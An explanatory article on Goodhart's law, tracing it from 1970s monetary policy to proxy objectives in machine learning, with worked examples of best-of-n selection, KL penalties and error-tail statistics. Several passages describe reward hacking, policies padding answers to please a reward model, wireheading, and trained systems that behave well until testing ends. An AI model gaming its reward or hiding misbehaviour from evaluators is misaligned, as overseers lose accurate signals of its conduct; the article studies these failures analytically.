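# Goodhart's Law and the Specification of Objectives for Machine Learning Systems

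## What Goodhart's law says and how it reaches machine learning

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975, and is now often cited in education, health care and university management. It also applies directly to machine learning, where engineers build a system by choosing a quantity that a computer can calculate and adjusting the system to make that quantity as high or as low as they can. They usually want something else from the system, which nobody can write down exactly, such as a helpful answer, a safe drive or a program that does its job.

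The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy is the measurable quantity that the system optimizes instead. Goodhart's law concerns what happens to the true objective when someone optimizes the proxy hard.

### The remark of 1975

In the early 1970s the Bank of England, like other central banks, wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. It had some influence over the quantity of money. Economists had estimated from past data how the demand for money moved with the rest of the economy, and Goodhart published one of these estimates with A. D. Crockett in the Bank's bulletin in 1970. A central bank that steered the stock of money would also steer spending, and through spending, prices, but only if this relation held. Even a target for credit gave assurance only so long as money and income kept a reasonably stable relation,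 according to the Bank of England's *Setting monetary objectives*.

In 1971 the British authorities changed how they managed money and credit. Goodhart called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), the reprint of his 1975 paper. His short reference entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), covers the wider history. Countries that adopted monetary targets tended to pick the definition of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the estimated relations had broken down. Goodhart thought some deterioration was natural after the oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74, but he was struck that the breakdowns looked worst for the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets.

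Goodhart named the pattern at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He said that any "observed statistical regularity" "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

The evidence was thinner than the law's later fame suggests. According to *The 1981 Budget*, the chancellor Denis Healey first announced a British target for M3, a broad measure of money, in July 1976. So the British evidence in 1975 probably concerned a relation that officials had relied on in running policy, not a published target. There is also a statistical reason to expect the chosen aggregates to disappoint. When a country picks the best-fitting of several measures, part of that fit is due to chance and won't last, so the measure would tend to fit less well afterwards even if nobody had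 tried to control anything.

### The popular wording

The version most people know came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the idea from Keith Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), which stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and treated it as a consequence of accountability, the practice of making people answer for numbers. Strathern's article, *'Improving ratings'*, grew out of a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge, and dealt with the auditing of British universities. One of her examples was that the more everybody expects good examination results, the less the results distinguish one student from another.

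The new wording dropped Goodhart's "tend to" and his reference to statistics. It also applied far more broadly, because Hoskin and Strathern were writing about any number one party uses to judge another, while Goodhart had in mind a relation between economic series.

Two related ideas are often mentioned alongside Goodhart's law. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, holds that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relations estimated under an old policy are a poor guide to the effects of a new one. Goodhart thought his law contained the core of Lucas's point and was a little broader, because the authorities who set a target also have an incentive to appear to have met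 it.

### Three claims inside one adage

"Ceases to be a good measure" can mean at least three things, some much more worrying than others: the measure may become less informative, further effort to raise it may become useless, or further effort may do harm.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) formalize these readings in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Each option has a true score *G* and a proxy score *M*. Optimization pressure is how hard a process pushes towards high proxy scores, and a simple way to model it is to keep only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold *m*, then keep raising *m*. The quantities that matter as *m* rises are the correlation between *G* and *M* among the remaining options and the average of *G* among them.

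In what Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign case, the correlation shrinks to zero while the average of *G* rises to its maximum. A university that admits only applicants with nearly perfect marks is in roughly this position. Marks hardly distinguish the admitted students from one another, so marks no longer work as a measure, but these students may well be the strongest who applied.

In the weak case, the average of *G* stays below some level short of its maximum, however high the threshold goes. Past a certain point, raising the threshold further increases the proxy score but not the true score. In the strong case, the average of *G* falls to its lowest possible value. This is more extreme than harm in the everyday sense, which requires only that the true score start to fall.

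Goodhart's and Strathern's own examples show that a measure can lose information or become useless as a target, but not that targeting it causes harm. Examination results that no longer distinguish between students have lost information. If the relation between money and income collapses, the central bank gains nothing by steering the money supply. The 1975 remark does not imply that doing so made inflation worse. Warnings about machine learning often need the claim of harm, and the adage alone does not support it.

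A Goodhart effect occurs when the true score levels off or falls while the proxy score keeps rising. If the true score falls, the turning point is the amount of optimization pressure at which it starts to fall.

### How an objective enters training

A machine learning model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers in small steps to improve the value of an objective function, a formula that grades the model's performance. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish between the ideal specification, which is a full statement of what the designer wants, the design specification, which is the objective the designer actually wrote, and the revealed specification, which is what the system does. The true objective corresponds to the ideal specification and the proxy to the design specification.

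The simplest kind of objective is a loss, a measure of error that training minimizes. An image classifier's loss measures how badly it labels a fixed set of pictures, but the goal is for it to label any picture correctly. A language model's basic loss measures how badly it predicts the next word of existing text. Rudner and Toner describe this prediction task as a powerful but far from perfect proxy for giving a sensible response to any prompt.

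For tasks that involve taking actions, designers more often write a reward function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes or actions. Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot that has to carry a mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking anything. A programmer might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and subtract points for slowness or for setting the mug down in the wrong spot. Each of these terms is reasonable, but none directly rewards the robot for not breaking anything.

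Some qualities are hard to specify even that way, and designers can instead learn the reward from people. Human judges compare pairs of outputs, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output the judges would prefer. That prediction serves as the reward. In an early experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, people repeatedly watched two videos of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from several hundred of these judgements, though nobody had written a formula for one. The proxy here is the reward model's prediction, which is two steps away from the true objective because the judges can pick the worse output and the model can mispredict their choice.

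When a computer can check the result, an automatic test can provide the reward. A program gets the reward if it passes a set of tests, and a mathematical answer gets it if it matches the known solution. This removes the human judge and the model trained to imitate that judge, but the tests are still a proxy, since a program can pass them all and still be wrong in cases they don't cover.

Proxies can still work. Rudner and Toner observe that much of the progress in machine learning has come on tasks where a good-enough proxy was easy to find. The difficulty grows with the complexity of the task and with misspecification. Misspecification here means any difference between the proxy and the true objective that changes which behaviour ranks higher. A proxy that doubles every true score is not misspecified, because the order stays the same.

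### Where the pressure comes from

One way Goodhart's law reaches machine learning is through people who can react to a rule, as they could in Goodhart's own setting. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, model a statistician who fits a prediction rule to unmanipulated past data, publishes it, and applies it to people who can alter their own figures at a cost, as a lender might when scoring credit applicants. Suppose the rule gives a figure the weight β, and inflating that figure by an amount *a* costs the applicant (*c*/2)*a*². The applicant gains β for every unit of inflation, so she inflates the figure more when its weight is larger, stopping at *a* = β/*c*. Her score is then too high by β²/*c*, and the errors add up over all the figures in the rule. The statistician can anticipate this and lower the rule's constant term, which makes the predictions accurate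 again. Applicants still inflate their figures because anyone who stopped would fall behind, so they bear the cost without gaining an advantage.

Training is a second source of pressure, and it does not require anyone to read the rule and try to beat it. In reinforcement learning, a policy, usually a trained network, determines the system's actions or outputs. The reward function scores each output, and the training algorithm changes the network's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This cycle repeats, often a very large number of times. If a bad kind of output scores well, the algorithm makes it more common as readily as it would a good one. The result is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which the system gets a high proxy score in a way that fails the true objective.

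Best-of-*n* sampling is a cruder method that applies the same pressure without further training. The system draws *n* outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. There is no selection when *n* = 1, and selection becomes stronger as *n* increases, so varying *n* is a convenient way to study Goodhart effects.

Engineers usually restrain reinforcement learning by penalizing the policy for moving too far from where it started. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is the sum, over all outputs *z*, of π(*z*) log[π(*z*)/π₀(*z*)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that used to be rare. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the training problem as maximizing the average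 reward minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the solution, each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(*r*/λ), where *r* is its reward. A large λ leaves the policy nearly as it was, while a λ close to zero puts almost all the probability on the output with the highest reward.

Gans also points out that the two methods are similar. Without training on human feedback, the user would have to draw several candidates and pick one, and the training makes that choice in advance.

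### A worked example with three outputs

Gans gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. A language model can answer a certain prompt in only three ways, here labelled A, B and C. The true score is how acceptable the answer really is to the user. The proxy is a flawed reward that mixes 60% of the true score with 40% of a spurious feature, which counts toward the reward but has no value to the user. Gans doesn't specify the feature, but it could be flattery.

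| Output | Probability | True score | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Without any selection, the mean true score is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. The proxy looks trustworthy at this stage because, as Gans notes, it correlates positively with the true score over the model's ordinary outputs. The correlation here is about 0.88. The problem is C, which has the lowest true score and the highest proxy score. Its discrepancy, the proxy score minus the true score, is +0.24, while those of A and B are negative. C is also rare enough that a designer who inspected twenty sampled outputs would have about a two-in-three chance of not seeing it.

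Gans works out what happens under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as the penalty shrinks. The best-of-*n* figures that follow are this reference's own arithmetic on his numbers. Best-of-*n* returns C whenever at least one of the *n* draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It returns B only if every draw is B, with probability 0.49ⁿ. In the remaining cases, with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ, it returns A. Weighting the true scores by these probabilities gives

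mean true score = 0.9(0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6 × 0.49ⁿ + 0.4(1 − 0.98ⁿ) = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| Draws (*n*) | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Mean proxy score | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.724 | <0.001 | 0.276 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 32 | 0.524 | <0.001 | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.662 |
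| 100 | 0.133 | <0.001 | 0.867 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

The formula explains the shape. The 0.49ⁿ term is the loss in mean true score from cases where every draw is B, and it becomes negligible within a few draws. The 0.98ⁿ term shrinks slowly as C becomes more likely to appear. Early selection therefore replaces mediocre answers with good ones, as intended, and the mean true score peaks at *n* = 4. After that, each extra draw mostly adds another chance of finding C, and by *n* = 19 the user would be better off with a single unselected answer. The mean proxy score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

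Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty follows a similar pattern. By the same kind of arithmetic, as λ decreases, the mean true score rises to about 0.862 when λ is near 0.035, then falls below its starting value once λ is under roughly 0.008. As λ approaches zero, the score approaches 0.4. This is Gans's own result, and it is an instance of the strong case, since no output has a lower true score. A policy that always returned C would have a KL divergence from the original of log(1/0.02), or about 3.9, while one that always returned A would have a divergence of about 0.7. A tight limit on KL divergence would therefore rule out the worst policy here and still permit the best one, but only because the bad output is rare to begin with.

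Gans chose the numbers to illustrate that strongly optimizing a proxy can do harm even when the proxy correlates well with the true objective. They are not evidence of how often this happens, although experiments on learned reward models have measured curves of the same general shape. The example, in which a rare output has an inflated score, also illustrates only one of the four mechanisms that researchers have distinguished.

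The outcome is also sensitive to small changes. If C's proxy score drops from 0.64 to 0.61 and nothing else changes, A has the highest proxy score, and the mean true score under best-of-*n* rises towards 0.9 with each additional draw. C's proxy score is still 0.21 too high and still wrongly places it above B, but more selection no longer lowers the mean true score.

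## Conceptual analysis: four ways a proxy fails under optimization

In Gans's example the harm came from one rare output with an inflated score. A proxy can also fail because its errors are random, because raising it does nothing for the true objective, or because somebody manipulates it. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called these four mechanisms extremal, regressional, causal and adversarial Goodhart, respectively. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, then gave each one a simple model. The mechanisms need different repairs. More careful measurement reduces random error, but it won't stop a loan applicant from lying.

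### Regressional: selecting for error

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy is the true score plus some error. An option can get a high proxy score by being good or by having a large positive error, and the highest scorers usually have some of both. Anyone who selects for the proxy therefore selects for error too. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, so the chosen players will probably be better than average, but they won't be as exceptional at basketball as they are in height.

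The size of the effect is easy to calculate for normal distributions. Suppose that the true score *G* has mean 0 and variance 1 across all options. The proxy score is *M* = *G* + ξ, where the error ξ is independent of *G* and has mean 0 and variance 0.25. One option has a proxy score of 3. Its true score could be 3 with no error, 2 with an error of 1, and so on. The probability density of a true score *g* is proportional to the density of *g* among all options times the density of the error 3 − *g* that would be needed:

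exp(−*g*²/2) × exp(−(3 − *g*)²/(2 × 0.25)) = exp(−½[*g*² + 4(3 − *g*)²]).

The expression in square brackets equals 5(*g* − 2.4)² + 7.2. The option's true score therefore follows a normal distribution with mean 2.4 and variance 1/5, and the other 0.6 of its proxy score is expected error. The same steps for any proxy score *m* give

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × Var(*G*)/(Var(*G*) + Var(ξ)) = *m*/1.25 = 0.8*m*.

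The option that scores 3 is still the best choice, because the expected true score, 0.8*m*, rises with *m*. A rival that scores 2.5 has an expected true score of 2.0 and only about a 26% chance of being better. But someone who expects the top option's true score to be 3 will overestimate it by 0.6 on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of learned reward models, derives the same formula and points out that if this were the only mechanism, the true score would always rise with the proxy score. Some other mechanism must therefore explain any turning point, where the true score starts to fall as the proxy score keeps rising.

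The highest-scoring option may not be the best one when some scores are noisier than others. If the error variance is 1 for the option that scores 3 and 0.25 for the option that scores 2.5, their expected true scores are 1.5 and 2.0, so the lower-scoring option is the better choice.

In machine learning, the same thing happens when a team trains fifty versions of a model, keeps the one that scores highest on a validation set, and reports that score. The chosen version was probably both good and lucky. Teams usually correct for this by testing it again on fresh examples, which gives an unbiased estimate of its performance but doesn't change which version they chose. Measuring more accurately before choosing also improves the choice. If the team averages four independent measurements, each with error variance 0.25, the variance of the average error is 0.0625, and an option with an average score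 of 3 has an expected true score of about 2.82.

The shrinkage formula is a simple case of a Bayesian estimate, which combines the measured score with prior knowledge of how true scores and errors are distributed. Demski and Garrabrant give an example where this knowledge helps a great deal. True scores have variance 1, and the proxy adds or subtracts exactly 10 with equal probability. An option with a proxy score of 10.5 almost certainly has a true score of 0.5, and one with a proxy score of −8.5 almost certainly has a true score of 1.5. The first option has the higher proxy score but is almost certainly worse, and the Bayesian estimate picks the second because it removes nearly all the noise.

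Demski and Garrabrant point out that this correction is often too large a calculation to carry out, and that it is reliable only under realizability, the assumption that the prior allows for the true process. A designer who assumes an error variance of 0.25 when it is really 1 will expect 2.4 from the option that scores 3 and get 1.5. If the same wrong variance is applied to every option, the mistake does not change their ranking. Assuming the wrong shape for the error distribution can be worse, since *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak Goodhart's law for normal errors but a strong one when errors have a sufficiently heavy tail.

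### Extremal: leaving the familiar range

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches options unlike those used to check the proxy, and the proxy no longer tracks the true objective there. Height is a useful guide to basketball ability among ordinary players. But a scout who searched hard enough for height alone would have picked Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres. Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

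Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In one, the designers fit a formula that is too simple, so its errors are small over the range they observed and large outside it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better, which then scores longer answers higher without limit.

An invented example shows how misleading the early evidence can be. Suppose an answer of *x* hundred words has a true score of *x* − 0.1*x*², and raters have only seen answers of up to 100 words. Within that range, the true score rises almost linearly with length. If the lengths are evenly spread, the correlation is above 0.999, so a reward model that only scores length looks excellent. Training then makes the answers longer. The true score peaks at 500 words, falls to zero at 1,000 and reaches −20 at 2,000,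 while the proxy score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that this problem occurs in practice, with optimized models in related experiments writing very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

The relation itself can also change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. A limit on which options are possible can have a similar effect. Suppose *G* and *M* both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, but no option has *G*² + *M*² above 25. Selecting for *M* raises *G* at first, to an average of about 2.7 when *M* is about 3.7. But any option with *M* close to 5 must have *G* close to zero, so the strongest selection loses nearly all the gain in *G* from moderate selection.

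Extreme options may also be too rare to affect the correlation in ordinary data, as with answer C in Gans's example. This makes extremal failures hard to foresee, and a designer who tests a proxy under weak optimization pressure may see no sign of them. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* similarly places regressional error within the normal range of experience and extremal failure outside it.

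One repair is to stop optimizing before selection leaves the range where the designers checked the proxy, which is the purpose of penalizing KL divergence. Another is to collect new judgements on the options that optimization produces and refit the proxy to them. A Bayesian estimate would also work in principle, if the prior gave enough weight to the ways the proxy might fail outside the checked range. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a prior can be trusted to do this, because a strong search finds the options that look best under that prior, including those that look good only because the prior is wrong.

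### Causal: raising the measure without the goal

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the true objective are correlated, but raising the proxy does not advance the true objective. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

Suppose a hospital wants to cure infections and judges its success by patients' temperature readings. An infection raises body temperature, which determines the reading. If the staff give every patient a drug that lowers fever, the readings improve but the infections remain. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intervention on an intermediary. If the staff write down false readings, that is metric manipulation. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe interventions on a shared cause. In their example, the same students tend to do well on two school tests, partly because general test-taking skill helps on both. When a teacher trains that skill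 in everyone, results on one test become a weaker guide to results on the other, and further training may achieve less.

The person who intervenes may have understood the system correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a developer can have an accurate model of wind speeds, use it to choose sites for many windmills, and find that the windmills have slowed the wind.

Answer length can also cause this kind of problem in a reward model. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model trained on such answers may learn to reward length, and the policy may then learn to pad its answers. The proxy score rises, but the answers contain no more information. This can happen at ordinary lengths, so keeping the policy within the range of lengths seen in training would not prevent it.

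The mechanism depends on intervention. If an engineer only picks the longest of several existing answers, the correlation between length and information still helps her. It stops helping when training changes what makes answers long. The remedy is to check whether a feature makes answers better before rewarding it. She could pad an answer without adding information and ask raters whether they prefer the padded version. If they don't, such pairs can go into the reward model's training data. This method handles only one known feature at a time. *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, still describes causality as a central question in formalizing the law.

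### Adversarial: other parties with their own goals

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another party with different goals exploits the proxy. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill them and collect it. They could raise the proxy, the number of dead cobras, without reducing the number of wild ones.

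An adversary can also benefit without any reward, by choosing first. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this fits a recruitment agency that wants its friends hired. The employer hires on a test score, which is ability plus luck. Knowing this, the agency puts forward friends who tested above their real ability and strangers who tested below it. The employer picks the top scorers and so hires the friends, even if friendship and luck were unrelated among all the people the agency could have sent.

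Goodhart returned to this kind of problem with Christopher Hennessy, in their model of loan applicants who inflate the figures that a published formula scores. Their statistician fits the formula to past records that were not inflated, using penalized regression. This method keeps the weights smaller at the expense of a slightly worse fit, so the formula reacts less to chance patterns in the data. Inflation changes what an applicant reports but not how likely the applicant is to repay.

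With quadratic costs, the resulting bias is the sum of the squared weights divided by the cost parameter *c*. Ridge regression caps the sum of the squared weights to prevent overfitting, so a tighter cap also reduces the damage from manipulation.

A statistician who knows the costs can remove the bias completely. She lowers the constant term, as described earlier, if the cost depends on the absolute amount of inflation, but has to lower the weights if it depends on the percentage. Suppose the honest data give a weight of 0.75 to some figure *x*, and *c* = 1. In the percentage version of the model, an applicant who faces a weight *b* inflates the figure by the fraction *b*, so it contributes *b*(1 + *b*)*x* to his score. Keeping the weight at 0.75 would make the contribution about 1.31*x*. If she lowers it to 0.5, applicants inflate by 50%, and the contribution is 0.5 × 1.5*x* = 0.75*x*, the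 same as in the honest data.

Hennessy and Goodhart turn this into a general procedure. The statistician takes a candidate set of weights, alters the old records as people facing those weights would have, and measures how well the candidate predicts the known outcomes from the altered records. She repeats this for other candidates and keeps the one that predicts best. The procedure therefore accounts for how people will respond to the formula, much as Lucas had asked economists to do with policy.

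The statistician doesn't bear the cost of the applicants' futile manipulation, so she penalizes large weights less than a social planner would. Averaging two models reduces this cost. If each model alone would lead to the same manipulation cost, averaging them cuts it by up to half, with the largest reduction when the models rely on entirely different figures.

The results assume that the statistician knows the cost of manipulation, and in the main model that cost is the same for everyone. Hennessy and Goodhart note that in related work by Frankel and Kartik, differences between people make it impossible to eliminate the bias. The equation for the corrected weight sometimes has no real solution. The analysis covers only linear formulas and was not tested on real applicants. It also treats every response to the formula as faking. An applicant who responds by paying off a debt may become a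 better risk, and a correction that assumes he is faking would unfairly lower his score.

In machine learning, the adversary might also be the trained system or something the training process produces. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search over a large enough space of possible systems is bound to include some that follow adversarial strategies. These would be hard to detect because they would have an incentive to behave well until testing ended. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says its experiments were unlikely to capture this effect because the models were not capable enough. Hennessy and Goodhart's repair would be difficult to apply here because it requires predicting how the adversary will respond and at what cost. Keeping the proxy secret can help against people, but only until they work it out.

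### How useful the classification is

A single failure often fits more than one category. Answer length served above as an example of both extremal and causal failure, as it does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Demski and Garrabrant have similar trouble classifying wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. They suggest that it could be extremal, because tampering is an outlier with an extraordinary score, or causal, because tampering breaks the link between the signal and the behaviour it was supposed to reward. They also leave open the possibility that it is a fifth kind. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the kinds often occur together.

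Part of the overlap comes from how the categories are defined. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critical response to Garrabrant's original list, observes that regressional and extremal Goodhart are defined statistically, while adversarial Goodhart is defined in terms of agents. This makes it hard to show that the categories are mutually exclusive or cover everything. In a reply, David Manheim argues that failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. If he is right, "adversarial" identifies who caused the failure, while the other three labels describe how the proxy failed. For example, a loan applicant who inflates his income commits metric manipulation, which is already a causal failure, and the adversarial label adds that he had a motive. The label is still useful because a person with a motive will look for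 another weakness once the designer has fixed this one.

According to the same critique, regressional Goodhart may not belong on the list. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relation between proxy and goal, but in the basketball example height is still a decent guide to ability among tall people. The earlier calculation supports the objection, since each extra point of proxy score adds an average of 0.8 points of true score, however high the proxy score already is. With normally distributed errors of equal size, regressional Goodhart is therefore a reason to distrust the forecast but not to stop optimizing.

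Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* presents a later scheme from the research group Convergence Analysis, which divides the subject differently and builds on causal diagrams.

The four definitions do not predict how common a failure is or how much harm it does. Manheim and Garrabrant correctly call the regressional kind unavoidable for any inexact measure, but its effect can be trivial. With an error variance of 0.01, an option that scores 3 has an expected true score of 2.97. Demski and Garrabrant suggest, only as a rough tendency, that regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial failures appear in that order as optimization increases. Hennessy and Goodhart's applicants are an exception, since they start inflating their figures as soon as the statistician publishes a formula. The classification is most useful as a checklist for choosing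 an objective. Estimating the danger requires knowing how the errors are distributed, and only observation can show how often systems exploit them.

### Whether there is one true objective

All four definitions compare the proxy with a true score. Charlie Steiner, who wrote a series of essays on Goodhart's law and learning human values, objects that people have no single set of true values to compare the proxy with. An observer has to infer their values from what they do and say. That means deciding which behaviour counts as evidence, which to dismiss as a mistake, how to resolve conflicts, and how to extend the result to situations the person has never faced. Different choices can lead to very different values, and Steiner thinks no set of choices is uniquely correct.

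A woman buys cigarettes every day and says she wants to quit. One system infers her values from her purchases and another from her statements. The harder each system optimizes, the further apart the outcomes will be, yet it isn't obvious that either set of values is the true one and the other a faulty proxy. Steiner's concluding essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, reinterprets the standard arguments as showing how different sets of inferred values diverge from each other.

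For many engineering tasks this changes little. Everyone involved agrees that the robot should not break the mug, and Steiner accepts that the two ways of talking look alike on easy problems. The objection is stronger against proposals for a system that learns human values in general and then acts on them.

One possible reply is that values may have an adequate description even if they are difficult to infer. Another is that the usual arguments assume the best case, in which a definite true score exists. If optimizing a proxy can go wrong even then, it would hardly be safe when there is no true score. This second reply supports the warnings about proxies more than the proposed repairs, because a Bayesian correction needs some true score to estimate. If reasonable ways of inferring a person's values disagree, more data about her behaviour may not settle which to use.

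## Statistical theory: how rare large errors decide the outcome

Even when every option has a definite true score, the proxy's errors can do great damage or almost none. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this difference using the model from the regressional case, *M* = *G* + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy. In most of their results ξ is independent of *G*, so a bad option is as likely as a good one to be overrated by any given amount. They keep only the top fraction α of options by proxy score and track the correlation between *M* and *G* among those options as α shrinks.

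The answer depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation among the top options falls to about zero, strong if it becomes negative, and infinite if the average true score falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi's later definitions, given above, use the average true score to separate weak from strong, so the same case can get different labels.

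### Three kinds of error with the same correlation

Suppose true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution with rate λ = 10. The discrepancy then exceeds *x* with probability e^(−10*x*) and has variance 0.01. The true scores have variance 1/12, so the correlation between proxy and true score over all options is √[(1/12)/(1/12 + 0.01)], or about 0.94.

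Now keep only the options with a proxy score of at least *m*, where *m* is 1 or more. An option with true score *g* passes if its error is at least *m* − *g*, which has probability e^(−10*m*) × e^(10*g*). Raising *m* shrinks the first factor equally for every option, so it removes good and bad options in the same proportion. The average true score among the survivors is therefore the same for every such *m*:

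E[*G* | *M* ≥ *m*] = 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ ≈ 0.90.

Almost exactly a tenth of all options score above 1 on the proxy. Keeping only the top tenth therefore raises the average true score from 0.50 to 0.90, and stricter selection raises it no further. The average proxy score keeps rising, from 1.10 in the top tenth to 1.33 in the top hundredth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state this result in terms of a noise-to-signal ratio ε, the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the true score. They convert λ to ε using a variance of 1 for *G* instead of 1/12, but the result is correct in terms of λ.

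The next table compares this case with normal errors and power-law errors of the same variance, so the overall correlation is 0.94 in every column. Under the power law, an error exceeds *x* with probability (0.067/*x*)^2.5, for *x* above 0.067. The density then falls as *x*^(−β) with β = 3.5, the value in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plots. The averages come from integrating the three distributions.

| Options kept | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
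|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Top 30% | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.842 |
| Top 10% | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.922 |
| Top 1% | 0.953 | 0.900 | 0.833 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.965 | 0.900 | 0.679 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.972 | 0.900 | 0.577 |

The columns are similar down to the top tenth of options, and the power law looks slightly better. The average true score under the power law peaks at about 0.925 when roughly 8% of options remain, then falls towards 0.5, the average with no selection, as selection tightens.

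The difference comes from how much more often the best option passes the threshold than the worst. With exponential errors, the best option is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to pass, whatever the threshold. With normal errors, this ratio grows as the threshold rises, so selection keeps improving the result. With power-law errors, the ratio at a threshold of *m* is (*m*/(*m* − 1))^2.5, which falls from 5.7 at a threshold of 2 to 1.27 at a threshold of 11. An error large enough to lift the best option past 11 is nearly large enough to lift the worst one past it too, so a very high score is almost no evidence that an option is good.

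El-Mhamdi and Hoang also explain why the correlation turns negative under a power law. The larger the error an option needs to pass the threshold, the further it tends to overshoot. Among options that pass a threshold of 2, those with a true score of 0 have an average proxy score of 3.33, while those with a true score of 1 average only 2.67. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart, but it is weak under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions because the average true score returns to 0.5 rather than falling to its minimum of 0. Raising the threshold past the turning point does harm in the everyday sense, but only compared with stopping earlier.

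*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the pattern to any bounded true score with independent errors. The outcome depends on how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls far out in the tail. If the slope keeps getting steeper, selection drives the true score to its maximum. If the slope settles at a constant, the true score reaches a plateau, and if the slope flattens towards zero, the true score returns to its average. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations with log-normal errors, the true score rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. The slope for a log-normal distribution flattens to zero, so the second rise must be either temporary or a numerical artefact.

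### How much selection a correlation allows

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for designers who know the overall correlation ρ. Selecting a share of the options smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. By their figures, a correlation of 0.9 allows selecting the top 49% (the formula gives 48%), and 0.99 allows the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

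The rule is meant for discrepancies with thicker tails than a normal distribution, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive it from cases where the true score is bounded. Even in those cases it can be too cautious. In the exponential example, following the rule would stop selection at the top 35%, where the average true score is 0.81, although continuing to the top 10% raises that average to 0.90. Once the variance of *G* is corrected, the plateau in this example starts at a share of about ε/√12, less than a third of the share given by the rule.

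For normal true scores and normal errors, the paper gives a much looser threshold of roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). A correlation of 0.9 then allows selecting the top 12%, and 0.99 allows one option in fifty billion. Beyond this threshold, the correlation among the remaining options is weak, but their average true score still rises, as it did in the regressional example.

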